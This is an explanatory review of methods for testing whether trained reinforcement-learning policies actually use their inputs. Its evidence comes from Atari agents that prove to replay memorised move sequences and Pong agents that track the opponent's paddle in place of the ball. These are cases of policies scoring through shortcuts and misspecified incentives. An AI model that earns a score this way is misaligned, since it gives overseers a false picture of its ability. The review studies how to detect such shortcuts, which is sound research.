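# Detecting when a trained policy is far simpler than its designers assumed

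## What it means for a policy to ignore its inputs, and how to test for it

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a chess program, the observation is the board and the action is a move. For a robot arm, the observation is a camera image, perhaps with a written instruction, and the action is a small movement. In most current systems, the rule is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training process sets instead of a person.

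In the standard definition of reinforcement learning, used in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), the policy picks an action in the current state, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards. Imitation learning needs no reward. Designers record the actions an expert took in different states and train the policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Both methods score the policy only on its output, so a policy that ignores half its inputs scores the same as one that uses all of them if both choose the same actions.

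A network's size limits how complicated its policy can be, but a large network can still learn a very simple one. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) measures a policy's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its actions from a given starting state. By that measure, a billion-weight network that outputs "turn left" at every step is as simple as a one-line script. In MountainCar, a standard exercise, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. Kohler and colleagues present a policy for it that consists of nine numbers and a comparison.

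Training also favours simple rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that networks trained by gradient descent learn the simple statistics of their data before the complicated ones. If a simple regularity already gets most of the reward, training may have little left to improve. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this effect in a method that samples several answers to one question and reinforces the better ones. If each answer is right with probability *p*, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵. This is about 94% at *p* = 0.5 and about 5% at *p* = 0.99. So once a shortcut (a cue that predicts the right action in training but that the designers didn't mean the policy to use) is right 99% of the time, few groups contain any difference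 in correctness for training to reinforce.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

An *unused input* is one that can be changed or removed without changing the policy's actions. For example, a driver who goes to the same shop every week may never look at the satnav, so covering its screen wouldn't change the route. If every observation is unused, the policy plays out a fixed sequence of actions and is called an *open-loop policy*.

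*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who has two equally good routes to the shop and takes one when the temperature is an even number and the other when it is odd. The temperature affects the route, but the driver would arrive just as soon by always taking the first one. This is *needless dependence*, where the actions vary with the input but removing that variation does not lower the score.

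Finally, the driver has heard on the radio that it will rain and can repeat the forecast if asked, but takes the same road in rain or sunshine. The information is *represented but does not control the action*. Watching the car can't distinguish this driver from one who had the radio off, because both take the same route. Someone who could read the driver's mind would find the forecast there and might well wrongly conclude that it influenced the choice of road.

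The dependence in these examples is causal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say in *Agent Incentives* that a policy *responds* to a variable if changing that variable would change the decision in at least one circumstance. The variable need not be an input. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. If race influences which school a student attends, the prediction responds to race even though the predictor was not given race. Deleting an input therefore may not remove its influence, because other inputs may carry the same information.

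### Measuring dependence in bits

Information theory puts a number on how far actions vary with inputs. The *entropy* of the actions, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), measures in bits how uncertain an onlooker is about the next action. The conditional entropy H(A|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker knows the input X. The *mutual information* I(X;A) is the difference between them, which gives the identity

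H(A) = I(X;A) + H(A|X).

The variety in a policy's actions can be split into the part that depends on the input and any that remains. For example, a policy might have four equally likely inputs and four possible actions.

| Policy | Entropy of the actions | Entropy left once the input is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different action for each input | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
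| One action for inputs 1 and 2, another for inputs 3 and 4 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same action always | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| An action picked at random, each equally likely | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The last row misleads people because the random policy's actions vary as much as those of the policy that matches every action to its input, but depend on the input no more than the constant policy's do. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) apply the same identity to the reasoning text of language models and warn that tracking entropy alone cannot reveal when mutual information falls to zero.

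Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, define policy complexity as the mutual information between states and actions. They penalized this quantity while training agents on two small grid mazes, and the agents with simpler policies earned less reward. The best move in those mazes differs from square to square, so an agent whose moves barely depend on its square does badly. In a task where one action is best in every state, a constant policy would avoid the penalty and lose no reward.

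Mutual information has two limits. First, it does not measure whether using an input improves the outcome. If odd and even temperatures are equally common, the driver who picks a route by whether the thermometer reads odd or even has one bit of mutual information between temperature and route, but that bit saves no time. Second, it does not show that the input causes the action. Suppose a game has no randomness and a policy plays a fixed list of moves. The same frame appears at the same moment in every game, followed by the same move, so the frames predict the moves perfectly (as long as no frame recurs with a different move). The mutual information is high even though the policy never uses the frames. Detecting this requires changing a frame and checking whether the move changes.

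### The tests

*Ablation* is the most direct intervention. The researcher removes, blanks or replaces an input, or a component inside the network, and measures how the actions or the score change. A large drop in the score shows that the network, as trained, relies on something in that input or component. But a black image or an empty instruction may be unlike anything in training, and the drop may come more from this unfamiliarity than from lost information. Ablating internal components raises the same problem. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns that setting a component to zero puts the network outside its normal range by construction. How the researcher presents the removal can also affect the result. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.1, given questions about images without the images, scored lower on three benchmarks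 when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess. An unchanged result is not conclusive either, since a second pathway may carry the same information.

Swapping an instruction or scene for another valid one, with everything else fixed, avoids the unnatural blank. Ye and colleagues built pairs of plots for this. In one pair, the question for both plots is the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which lies at (−1, −1) in one plot and (6, −1) in the other. A model that answers without the image and always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer for both plots, so it scores exactly zero on getting both right when the correct answers differ. If a swap changes the action, the policy depends on the input, but telling whether that dependence is useful requires comparing scores. If the action stays the same through ten swaps, it might still change on an eleventh.

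A *blind baseline* is a policy trained or built without the input from the start. It measures how much the input adds to the score. Ablation can't measure this, because a network trained with images may fail without them even where another network could have done well. Ye and colleagues ran both tests on a small vision-language model trained on geometry problems. Training with the real images raised accuracy by 0.238 from a base of 0.175. Training with every image replaced by plain gray still raised it by 0.125, as long as the model saw real images at test time. Without images at test time, no version gained more than 0.05 over the base model. Ablation alone would have suggested that the model had learned from its images, but the blind-trained model shows that about half of the gain needed no images in training. In a larger model, the share was 78%.

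Blind scores also need a correction for guessing. Ye and colleagues compute the share of performance that remains without the image as (blind − *c*) / (sighted − *c*), where *c* is the score expected by chance. Two visual benchmarks, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, had similar raw ratios of blind to sighted score, at 0.83 and 0.85, but the correction lowered them to 0.27 and 0.66.

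Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output by some chosen measure. They are useful for suggesting where to look, but they are weak evidence, because a policy can be influenced by an input it doesn't need and because most methods blur or mask pixels in ways the real environment never would. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on such maps. Only 3 came with any further experimental evidence. They recommend using the map to form a hypothesis, then testing it by moving objects in the game itself and checking whether the saliency pattern follows them.

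A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If the probe can tell from those numbers which instruction the network received, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Early work largely assumed that it did, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from positions that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, altering certain positions flipped the answer even though probes recovered little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features that both the probe and the model rely on flips the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe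 relies on.

Barez and colleagues describe a way to test whether a network uses the information a probe reads. If the probe reads a property along a direction *w*, the researcher removes that direction from the activation *h*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*, and checks whether behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the network was using the property, provided that the subtraction did not damage anything else. If behaviour stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the network ignores the property, again because the network may also encode it elsewhere.

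Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe activation injection for robots in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They record the activations at chosen layers while the robot performs task A. Then they start task B and, at every time step, replace the activations at the same layers with the recorded ones, letting the rest of the network run as usual. If the robot moves as it did in task A, the injected activations were enough to produce that behaviour. But they may also carry much more than the information the researcher is interested in.

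The direction in which activations are copied also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying them the other way shows which are necessary. If two components each carry the instruction and either is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring one will bring the behaviour back, but corrupting only one will not disrupt it. A researcher who ran only the corruption experiment would conclude that neither component matters.

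The last test is to extract a small program from the network. Kohler and colleagues train decision trees, linear formulas and small networks to imitate a large one. Danesh and colleagues convert the network into a machine with a finite number of states, then remove the branches that depend on the observation one at a time, keeping each deletion that does not lower the score. This reduced a network that plays the video game Pong to a fixed sequence of moves with no loss in score. A successful extraction proves that a small rule is enough for that score in that environment, but not that the network was computing that rule. The original Pong network was not quite doing so, since it did branch on its observations. A failed extraction could mean that the task needs a complicated policy or that the search missed a simple one. For example, both explanations are possible for the simulated robots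 and Atari games on which Kohler and colleagues fell short of the original on average, though they almost always matched it on simple control tasks.

### What a matching blind score implies

If a policy without some input scores as well as the policy that has it, a reasonable hypothesis is that the incentive did not require the input. This hypothesis needs to be tested in each case.

In the exact definition by Everitt and colleagues, an observation is *material* if removing it lowers the best score that any policy could attain. Experiments, however, compare trained policies, which may fall well short of the best. If a blind policy and a sighted one both reach 60 points, then reaching 60 does not require sight. But a better-trained sighted policy might reach 90, in which case the task did reward sight and training failed to produce a policy that benefited from it.

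*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a benchmark requires one of its inputs. An agent receives a written route and has to follow it through photographs of real houses. In houses absent from training, the full model reached the destination 19.6% of the time, and a version that never received images reached it 22.1% of the time. Both had trained by moving along the correct route regardless of what they predicted. When the agents instead trained on the consequences of their own choices, the full model scored 21.8% and the version without images 13.9%. Vision clearly helped under the second training method, so the first result was partly a failure of training. But the best score without images is still marginally higher than the best score with them, so these results don't settle whether the benchmark required vision in unfamiliar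 houses.

A *misspecified incentive* here means a reward, a training set or an evaluation score that a policy can satisfy without the behaviour the designers wanted. The definition includes the training set because it affects what a policy must do to earn the reward. Ye and colleagues trained a model on plots in which only the image revealed the answer, and rewarded correct, properly formatted answers. The model's accuracy at finding the right point in new, more crowded plots rose from 0.425 to 0.875. When they added a caption that gave away the answer to each training question, but kept the same images, reward and learning algorithm, the gain was nearly two thirds smaller.

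Evaluation scores can be misleading in the same way. Thomason and colleagues tested models on two sets of questions about simulated rooms. The designers of the first set had randomised the scenes so that a question alone would not reveal its answer. The full model scored 88.3% on this set, while a model given only the question scored 41.7%, no better than always giving the most common answer. On the second set, the full model scored 64.0%. The question-only model scored 48.8%, partly because some answers were much more common than others. For example, half the bathtubs in the questions about bathtub colour were grey. A high score on the second set is therefore much weaker evidence that a model uses visual information about the room.

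The definition excludes failures of the training process, where the incentive rewarded using the input but the policy never learned to use it. It also excludes inputs that a good policy has no reason to use. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a fitness tracker that recommends how many calories to eat. The tracker has a step count and estimates walking distance from it. It can ignore the distance without making its recommendations worse, so the incentive doesn't need fixing.

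## Atari agents that reduce to a fixed sequence of moves

Researchers test reinforcement learning on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, through the Arcade Learning Environment. This program sends a policy's joystick moves to an emulator of the console and returns the screen image and the score. Danesh and colleagues trained policies on seven of these games and found that, in all seven, they could remove all of the screen's influence on what the policy did next without lowering the score. This is surprising because a policy that wins every point at a game like Pong would seem to be tracking the ball.

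The agents' policies were recurrent networks. At each step, the network reads the new frame, updates the memory it carries from the previous step and picks a move. Such a network can in principle count steps and play out a memorised list of moves. But its memory is 32 continuous numbers with no assigned meaning, so reading them does not reveal whether the network is doing this.

### Turning a network into a finite-state machine

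*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) introduced the conversion method, which turns a recurrent network into a Moore machine. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each labelled with one action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

They start by running the trained network and recording its memory at each step, along with the features it computes from each frame. They then train two autoencoders, one on the memories and one on the features. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct it on the other side. In this case each unit in the narrow layer can only be −1, 0 or 1, so every memory and every frame gets a discrete code. The usual squashing function, tanh, is steep around zero and rarely settles on the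 middle value, so they replace it with

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat at zero. Finally, they splice both autoencoders into the original network, so that memory and features have to pass through the narrow layers. If the score suffers, they train the spliced network further to match the original's action probabilities. Each code that turns up during play becomes a state or an observation in the machine, and the recorded transitions fill in the table.

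Koul and colleagues checked the method on small artificial tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, called Blind, the observations carry no useful information and the policy has to count steps. After they merged equivalent states, the extracted machine had ten states and a single observation symbol, so its transitions couldn't depend on the observations. Across three such tasks and four sizes of autoencoder, they recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 runs.

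They then tried six Atari games. The machines for Bowling and Freeway also had a single observation symbol, so their moves did not depend on the screen. In Freeway, where the task is to get a chicken across a busy road, the policy pressed Up at every step. The Bowling policy played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop, which they say was not obvious from watching it play. The smallest machine for Pong had three states and ten observation symbols, and the current observation alone determined the next move. The Pong policy therefore appeared to react to the screen without using memory.

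The Pong result depended on how Danesh and colleagues had simplified the machine. Merging states makes a machine smaller, but it can also make the machine look more dependent on its input. One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and never branched. After standard minimization, it had 19 states and branched at all of them, because many moments in the match now shared a state and the machine needed the frame to determine which came next. Both versions score 100, though only the smaller one seems to depend on the screen. One of their Pong machines went from no branching states to three in the same way.

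### Deleting the branches one at a time

Danesh and colleagues therefore began with the large machine and simplified only how they drew it. They collapsed any run of states with no branches into a single arrow, unrolled loops that the policy passes through only once per visit, and merged parallel arrows between the same two states. They also set aside the moments at the start and end of a game when moves have no effect. This left the *decision points*, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

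For each decision point, they asked which pixels tipped the choice. Their tool, differential attention, adapts a saliency method called integrated gradients, which normally compares an image with a blank or noisy one. They compared two real frames that had sent the machine down different branches. For each feature *f* whose code differed between frames *o*₁ and *o*₂, the method gives every pixel *i* a share *Sᵢ* of the difference, so that

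Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂).

The comparison avoids unnatural images, but it only shows what influenced the choice. To find out whether the choice mattered, they deleted branches and checked how each deletion affected the score, a step they call *functional pruning*. They started with the least-used branch at each decision point, and whenever the machine would have taken a deleted branch, they sent it down the most-used one instead. That branch may contain different moves, so a pruned policy can play differently from the original.

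They ran this on the seven games and on three simple control tasks, with two sizes of autoencoder for each.

| Task | Decision points before → after, smaller size | Decision points before → after, larger size | Score before → after, smaller size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 21 → 21 |
| Bowling | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 60 → 60 |
| Boxing | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout | 4 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 404 → 404 |
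| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 → 0 | 34 → 0 | 3,060 → 3,060 |
| Seaquest | 46 → 0 | 18 → 0 | 2,580 → 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 → 0 | 35 → 0 | 1,820 → 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 → 2 | 7 → 2 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 → 2 | 79 → 2 | −77.1 → −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 → 184 | 249 → 230 | 180.4 → 172.2 |

The control tasks show that pruning doesn't simply delete everything. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright from a random starting position. The pruned machine pushes left until the pole's velocity crosses a threshold, then pushes right, and both of its decision points are necessary. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down safely, pruning kept 94% of the decision points at the smaller size, and removing the rest lowered the score slightly.

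Danesh and colleagues repeated the Atari analysis with R2D2, a more recent learning algorithm, whose policies scored about 10,000 at Ms. Pac-Man and over 50,000 at Space Invaders. Pruning again removed every decision point in all seven games without reducing performance, so weak training doesn't explain the result.

The scores in the table compare each machine with its pruned version, so they leave out any loss from converting the network into a machine. When Koul and colleagues converted a Breakout network that scored 773, the best resulting machine scored 423. It never learned to press the fire button after clearing the first board, as the game requires.

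### The odd and even rounds of Pong

The policy behind the larger Pong machine wins each point with nearly the same "kill shot". After the reductions, the machine had one decision point left, which it reached once per round before entering one of three loops.

In Pong, the ball started each round in a very slightly different place depending on whether the round was odd or even, and the policy had learned a separate loop of moves for each case. Danesh and colleagues deleted all but one of the branches, and the policy still won 21–0. The frames that sent the policy into different loops looked almost the same. Differential attention picked out the ball and the tips of the paddles, where a human player would look, so someone relying on saliency maps could easily have concluded that the policy was aiming its shot.

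The Ms. Pac-Man machine had many more branches, but they were no more useful. The policy took most of them only once and repeated no transition more than four times in a game. At one decision point, the policy attended mainly to a spot in the middle of the maze that showed whether Pac-Man was there, and less to a spot that showed whether a ghost was. Removing every branch raised the score by 20 points, so the policy had been using the branches as landmarks without gaining anything from them, even though both spots seem relevant to play.

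The ball's position changed which loop the Pong policy entered, but the policy would have scored just as well if it had ignored the ball.

### The objection that the games are deterministic

These versions of the games are deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result. Replaying the moves that any policy made in a winning game would therefore produce the same score, even if the policy had used the screen to choose them.

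Danesh and colleagues reply that a network will not necessarily learn a fixed solution just because one exists. Most of their networks did not, since they branched on the screen input, but pruning showed that these branches did not serve a more general strategy. A replay cannot show this because it copies the result of every choice the policy made, whereas pruning removes some of those choices and tests whether the policy still does well.

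The reply is less convincing as an account of how the networks used the screen overall. A deterministic machine in a deterministic game plays the same game every time, so a decision point can appear only if the machine returns to an earlier state during that game and receives a different observation. The Boxing machine had almost as many observation symbols as states and never continued in two different ways from the same state. Its zero decision points don't show that the network would have ignored the opponent if the opponent had moved differently, because the machine has no entries for frames that never occurred. Testing this would require changing what happens in the game.

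### Randomly repeated actions

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed a standard way to do this, called *sticky actions*. If the policy chooses action *a* at time *t*, the game executes

- *a* with probability 1 − *p*,
- the previously executed action again with probability *p*,

with *p* = 0.25. The policy can't know in advance when a move will be late. If a memorised sequence changes its move 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the environment's official documentation, 25% was the highest value at which human testers noticed no delay in the controls.

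To show the problem, Machado and colleagues used the Brute, an algorithm some of them had built to exploit determinism. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to find a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. They compared the Brute with DQN, the first deep-learning algorithm to reach human-level scores on many Atari games, and trained both with and without sticky actions.

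| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's score changed by at most 11%. In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute would have looked about twice as good as DQN based on the deterministic scores alone.

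DQN's steady scores come from separate agents trained under each condition. They show that DQN can learn to cope with sticky actions when it trains with them, but they are not evidence that an agent trained in the deterministic game would cope.

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained three Breakout agents without sticky actions. Their image-processing layers had fixed random weights, and only the later layers learned. When Norton tested the agents with sticky actions on, one agent's score fell from 351 points to 26, another's from 303 to 26, and the third's from 221 to 130.

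These agents had no memory beyond the last four frames, so they couldn't have been counting steps and had to use the screen to determine where they were in the game. When Norton silenced the neurons that carried information from the image, their scores dropped to about 2. An agent can therefore depend completely on its input and still have learned little more than what to do in one particular run of the game. Blanking the screen would only show that such an agent uses its input, but making a few of its moves late would show how few situations it can handle.

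Memorisation may not fully explain the drop. Agents with frozen image layers scored only 49 to 63 points with sticky actions, even when Norton introduced these gradually during training. Their random image features may have been too poor for playing Breakout reactively. An agent with fully trained layers, which had practised with sticky actions, scored 298 with them and 388 without.

Sticky actions also can't detect the simplest kind of policy, such as always pressing Up, because repeating the previous action changes nothing. The Freeway policy that Koul and colleagues extracted always pressed Up and scored 21, so it would have passed the test. Comparing it with better agents does reveal the problem, since DQN scores about 32. Norton likewise reports that always pressing Up earns roughly 65% of the best possible score, and that 17–25% of ordinary, fully trainable agents get stuck there. Responding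 to the traffic would therefore have earned a higher score in Freeway, but training failed to find the better policy. The Pong policy already had the maximum score, so the deterministic game offered no further reward for using observations.

### Where the pruning method fails

Danesh and colleagues tried to repeat the pruning experiment on Atari games with randomness added, but they did not get machines they could analyse, and they report no pruning results for these games. The sequences of states from different episodes overlapped a little, but most states appeared in only one episode.

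They suggest two explanations. The conversion may be too crude, giving different codes to situations that the network treats alike. Or the network may store many fixed patterns and respond to a new situation with whichever fits best. This would mean that randomness made the policy memorise more without improving its grasp of the game. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, so their main finding applies only to deterministic Atari.

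The control tasks don't fill this gap. Pruning kept useful branches in those tasks, which contain randomness, but they also give the policy a few measurements, such as the pole's angle, instead of an image. A fairer comparison would train the same network on the same Atari game with and without sticky actions, then prune both policies.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts state machines from recurrent policies in uncertain environments so that formal verification tools can check them. The machines have probabilistic transitions or actions and are fitted to a network's sampled behaviour. A close fit makes a policy easier to check, but it doesn't alone show which of the policy's observations earn reward.

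### What researchers use now

Before sticky actions, the usual remedy was to begin each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. This stops a single memorised list of moves from working, but the game is still deterministic after the start, so there are at most 31 starts to learn. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule and that the idle steps have no effect in Freeway. They also considered replacing some moves with random ones, but in games such as Q\*bert a single wrong move can send the player off the edge. With sticky actions, a careful player can usually avoid the fall by releasing the direction early.

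Their recommendation to repeat actions at random is now official, but many researchers don't follow it. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists two registered versions of each game. One follows the recommendation by repeating actions 25% of the time. The other never repeats them, and the page calls it "the most popular environment". Castro (2025) says in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that random idle starts also remain the default in most implementations.

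Recent work is also split over whether to use sticky actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses them on 57 games. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) uses Atari 100k, a popular benchmark for learning from about two hours of play, and notes that all its games are deterministic. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) examines released models that predict a game's next frame, which were also trained without sticky actions.

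An agent scored on the deterministic version hasn't necessarily memorised its moves. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports its main results without sticky actions, then repeats both training and testing with them, and the agent still beats the human baseline. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software library with sticky actions on by default, found that they usually lower scores but don't change the ranking of the two algorithms it compared. The setting therefore matters much more for working out what a particular trained policy does than for comparing how well algorithms learn, where it may make little difference.

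### Which decisions earn the score

Functional pruning tests whether a policy needs observations to select its actions. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the policy needs to select every action, by replacing some of its choices with a default, usually repeating the previous action.

Pouget and colleagues borrowed their method from software testing, where engineers locate a bug by finding the lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. They ran many games in which a default policy replaced the trained policy in a random set of states, and marked each game as a success or failure by its score. A state ranks high if games tend to succeed when the trained policy acts there and fail when the default does. To test the ranking, they let the trained policy act only in the top-ranked states, and added more states until it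 regained 90% of its original score.

In CartPole, the most important decisions came when the pole was close to falling, although it was upright most of the time. The policy needed to act on only 22% of steps. In Pong it needed to act on 42%, compared with 78% when the states were ranked at random. In Breakout it needed to act on 54%.

Most Atari games gave much weaker results. Of the 23 games tested, six never regained 90% of the score, because the test runs had missed too many of the states that mattered. In 13 of the other 17, the policy still had to act on at least 84% of steps. The paper's headline figures look better because they count states instead of steps. In Space Invaders, for example, the policy kept its own choices in only 30% of the states, but those states made up 93% of its steps. The state count also includes states that came up only because the default action had led the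 game into an unusual position.

This is compatible with the pruning result for Space Invaders, where Danesh and colleagues removed all 102 decision points without hurting performance. The two experiments used different networks, but both results could hold even for a single network. A policy that ignores the screen can still play a complex sequence of moves, and it may fail if most of those moves are replaced with the previous one. The pruned Space Invaders machine ignored the screen but still had 1,314 states, so its fixed sequence was long and detailed.

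Ranking states one at a time can also miss important decisions. If either of two decisions is enough to save the game, each may look unimportant, but replacing both would lose it. Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, rank groups of states to catch such cases. In the game Krull, their best grouping recovered more of the score than the single-state ranking when the same share of the policy's own actions was kept. Functional pruning is less prone to this problem because Danesh and colleagues also measured the score with all the deleted branches removed at once.

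## Game agents that follow a stand-in for the goal

A policy trained with sticky actions can't rely on a memorised list of moves, so it has to react to the screen, but it may react to the wrong part. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Pong agents with sticky actions and found that the agents used the opponent's paddle as a shortcut, following it to position their own and largely ignoring the ball.

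### Reading the rule off a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues found this by building agents whose stages a person can inspect. The first stage lists the objects on the screen, such as the ball and the two paddles, with their positions, sizes and colours. For the experiments, they took this list from OCAtari, which reads the objects from the console's memory. The second stage computes relations between objects from a fixed set of functions, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third stage uses these numbers to choose a move.

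The third stage starts as a small neural network, which is easier to train by reinforcement learning. After training, an algorithm called VIPER distils the network's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers that ends in a move. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can work out a distance from two positions by itself.

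The agents built this way scored about as well as ordinary deep agents, which choose moves directly from pixels. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for the deep agents. The researchers examined one branch of the Pong tree, which chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles.

This works because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. When Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames, the correlation was 99.6%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle will therefore usually line up with the ball too.

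They suggest that the agents relied on the paddle instead of the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This could explain an agent that takes the screen image as input, but it is less convincing for the decision-tree agents, which got object positions from the console's memory.

### Hiding the opponent

The tree doesn't show what an ordinary deep agent does, so Delfosse and colleagues changed the game and tested both kinds of agent. In one version the opponent was invisible but still played, and in another it stopped moving after returning the ball. Neither change should hinder a player who watches the ball. With the opponent hidden, both agents fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the normal game.

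The agents never saw a screen without an opponent in training, so unfamiliarity might explain part of the drop. The motionless opponent is a better test because every object stays visible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports results from this test for agents trained with six deep learning algorithms. Five scored between 5 and 20 in the normal game but between −13 and −18 against the motionless opponent. The sixth, IMPALA, went from 9 to 6. It was weaker than most of the others in the normal game, but it seems not to have depended on the opponent in the same way, so training on Pong doesn't always produce this shortcut.

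Delfosse and colleagues repaired their own agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents averaged a score of 17.5 in the normal game and could also play when the opponent was hidden. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach, which doesn't require knowing where the opponent is.

The retrained agents are a blind baseline, and they show that seeing the opponent's position adds essentially nothing to the score, even though the original agents lost almost all of their score without it.

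A second fix left the opponent visible but added a small reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either. In normal Pong, an untrained agent playing at random takes about 2,230 steps to score its first point, and the extra reward cut the time to a winning shot to about 820 steps. The rarity of points may have made agents more likely to rely on the opponent, though the extra reward also directly encouraged them to follow the ball.

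### What a saliency map can establish

Delfosse and colleagues also made saliency maps for the deep Pong agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent playing properly. They correctly showed that the opponent's paddle influenced the agent's moves, but not that the agent would be helpless without it.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had obtained a quite different map for Pong. Their method blurs a small patch of the current frame around a point (*i*, *j*) and measures how much the network's output changes:

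S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, I_t) − π(I₁, …, I′_t)‖².

Here π is the list of raw scores the network gives the possible moves, I₁ to I_t are the frames so far, and I′_t is the current frame with the patch blurred. Their agent won over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball", and they concluded that the agent was probably exploiting the game's determinism by playing a precise series of moves. From watching it play, they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and aiming at the top.

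That conclusion is plausible, since Danesh and colleagues later reduced other Pong policies to fixed sequences. But Atrey and colleagues list it among claims that nobody had backed with an experiment, and the formula allows another explanation. The formula blurs only the current frame, and this agent had a memory, so it could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames and barely reacted to the blur. A region that isn't highlighted may therefore still matter. Moving the ball to a new path and watching the paddle would have been a better test.

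Greydanus and colleagues also tested their saliency maps on agents they had trained with and without hints. They added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most likely move, and trained one set of agents to imitate the expert with these hints present. A control set saw random values in the same pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart from their play, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which agents used the hints. They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. The share who picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy was 35.5% without the maps and 58.1% with them.

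The hints were easy to spot because they were in a part of the screen that players don't need. In Pong, the shortcut is an object that a good player might reasonably watch, so seeing it highlighted doesn't raise suspicion.

Atrey and colleagues tested three common kinds of claim by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not consistently move with it, and grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right. The agent may have been reacting to the location as much as to the tunnel.

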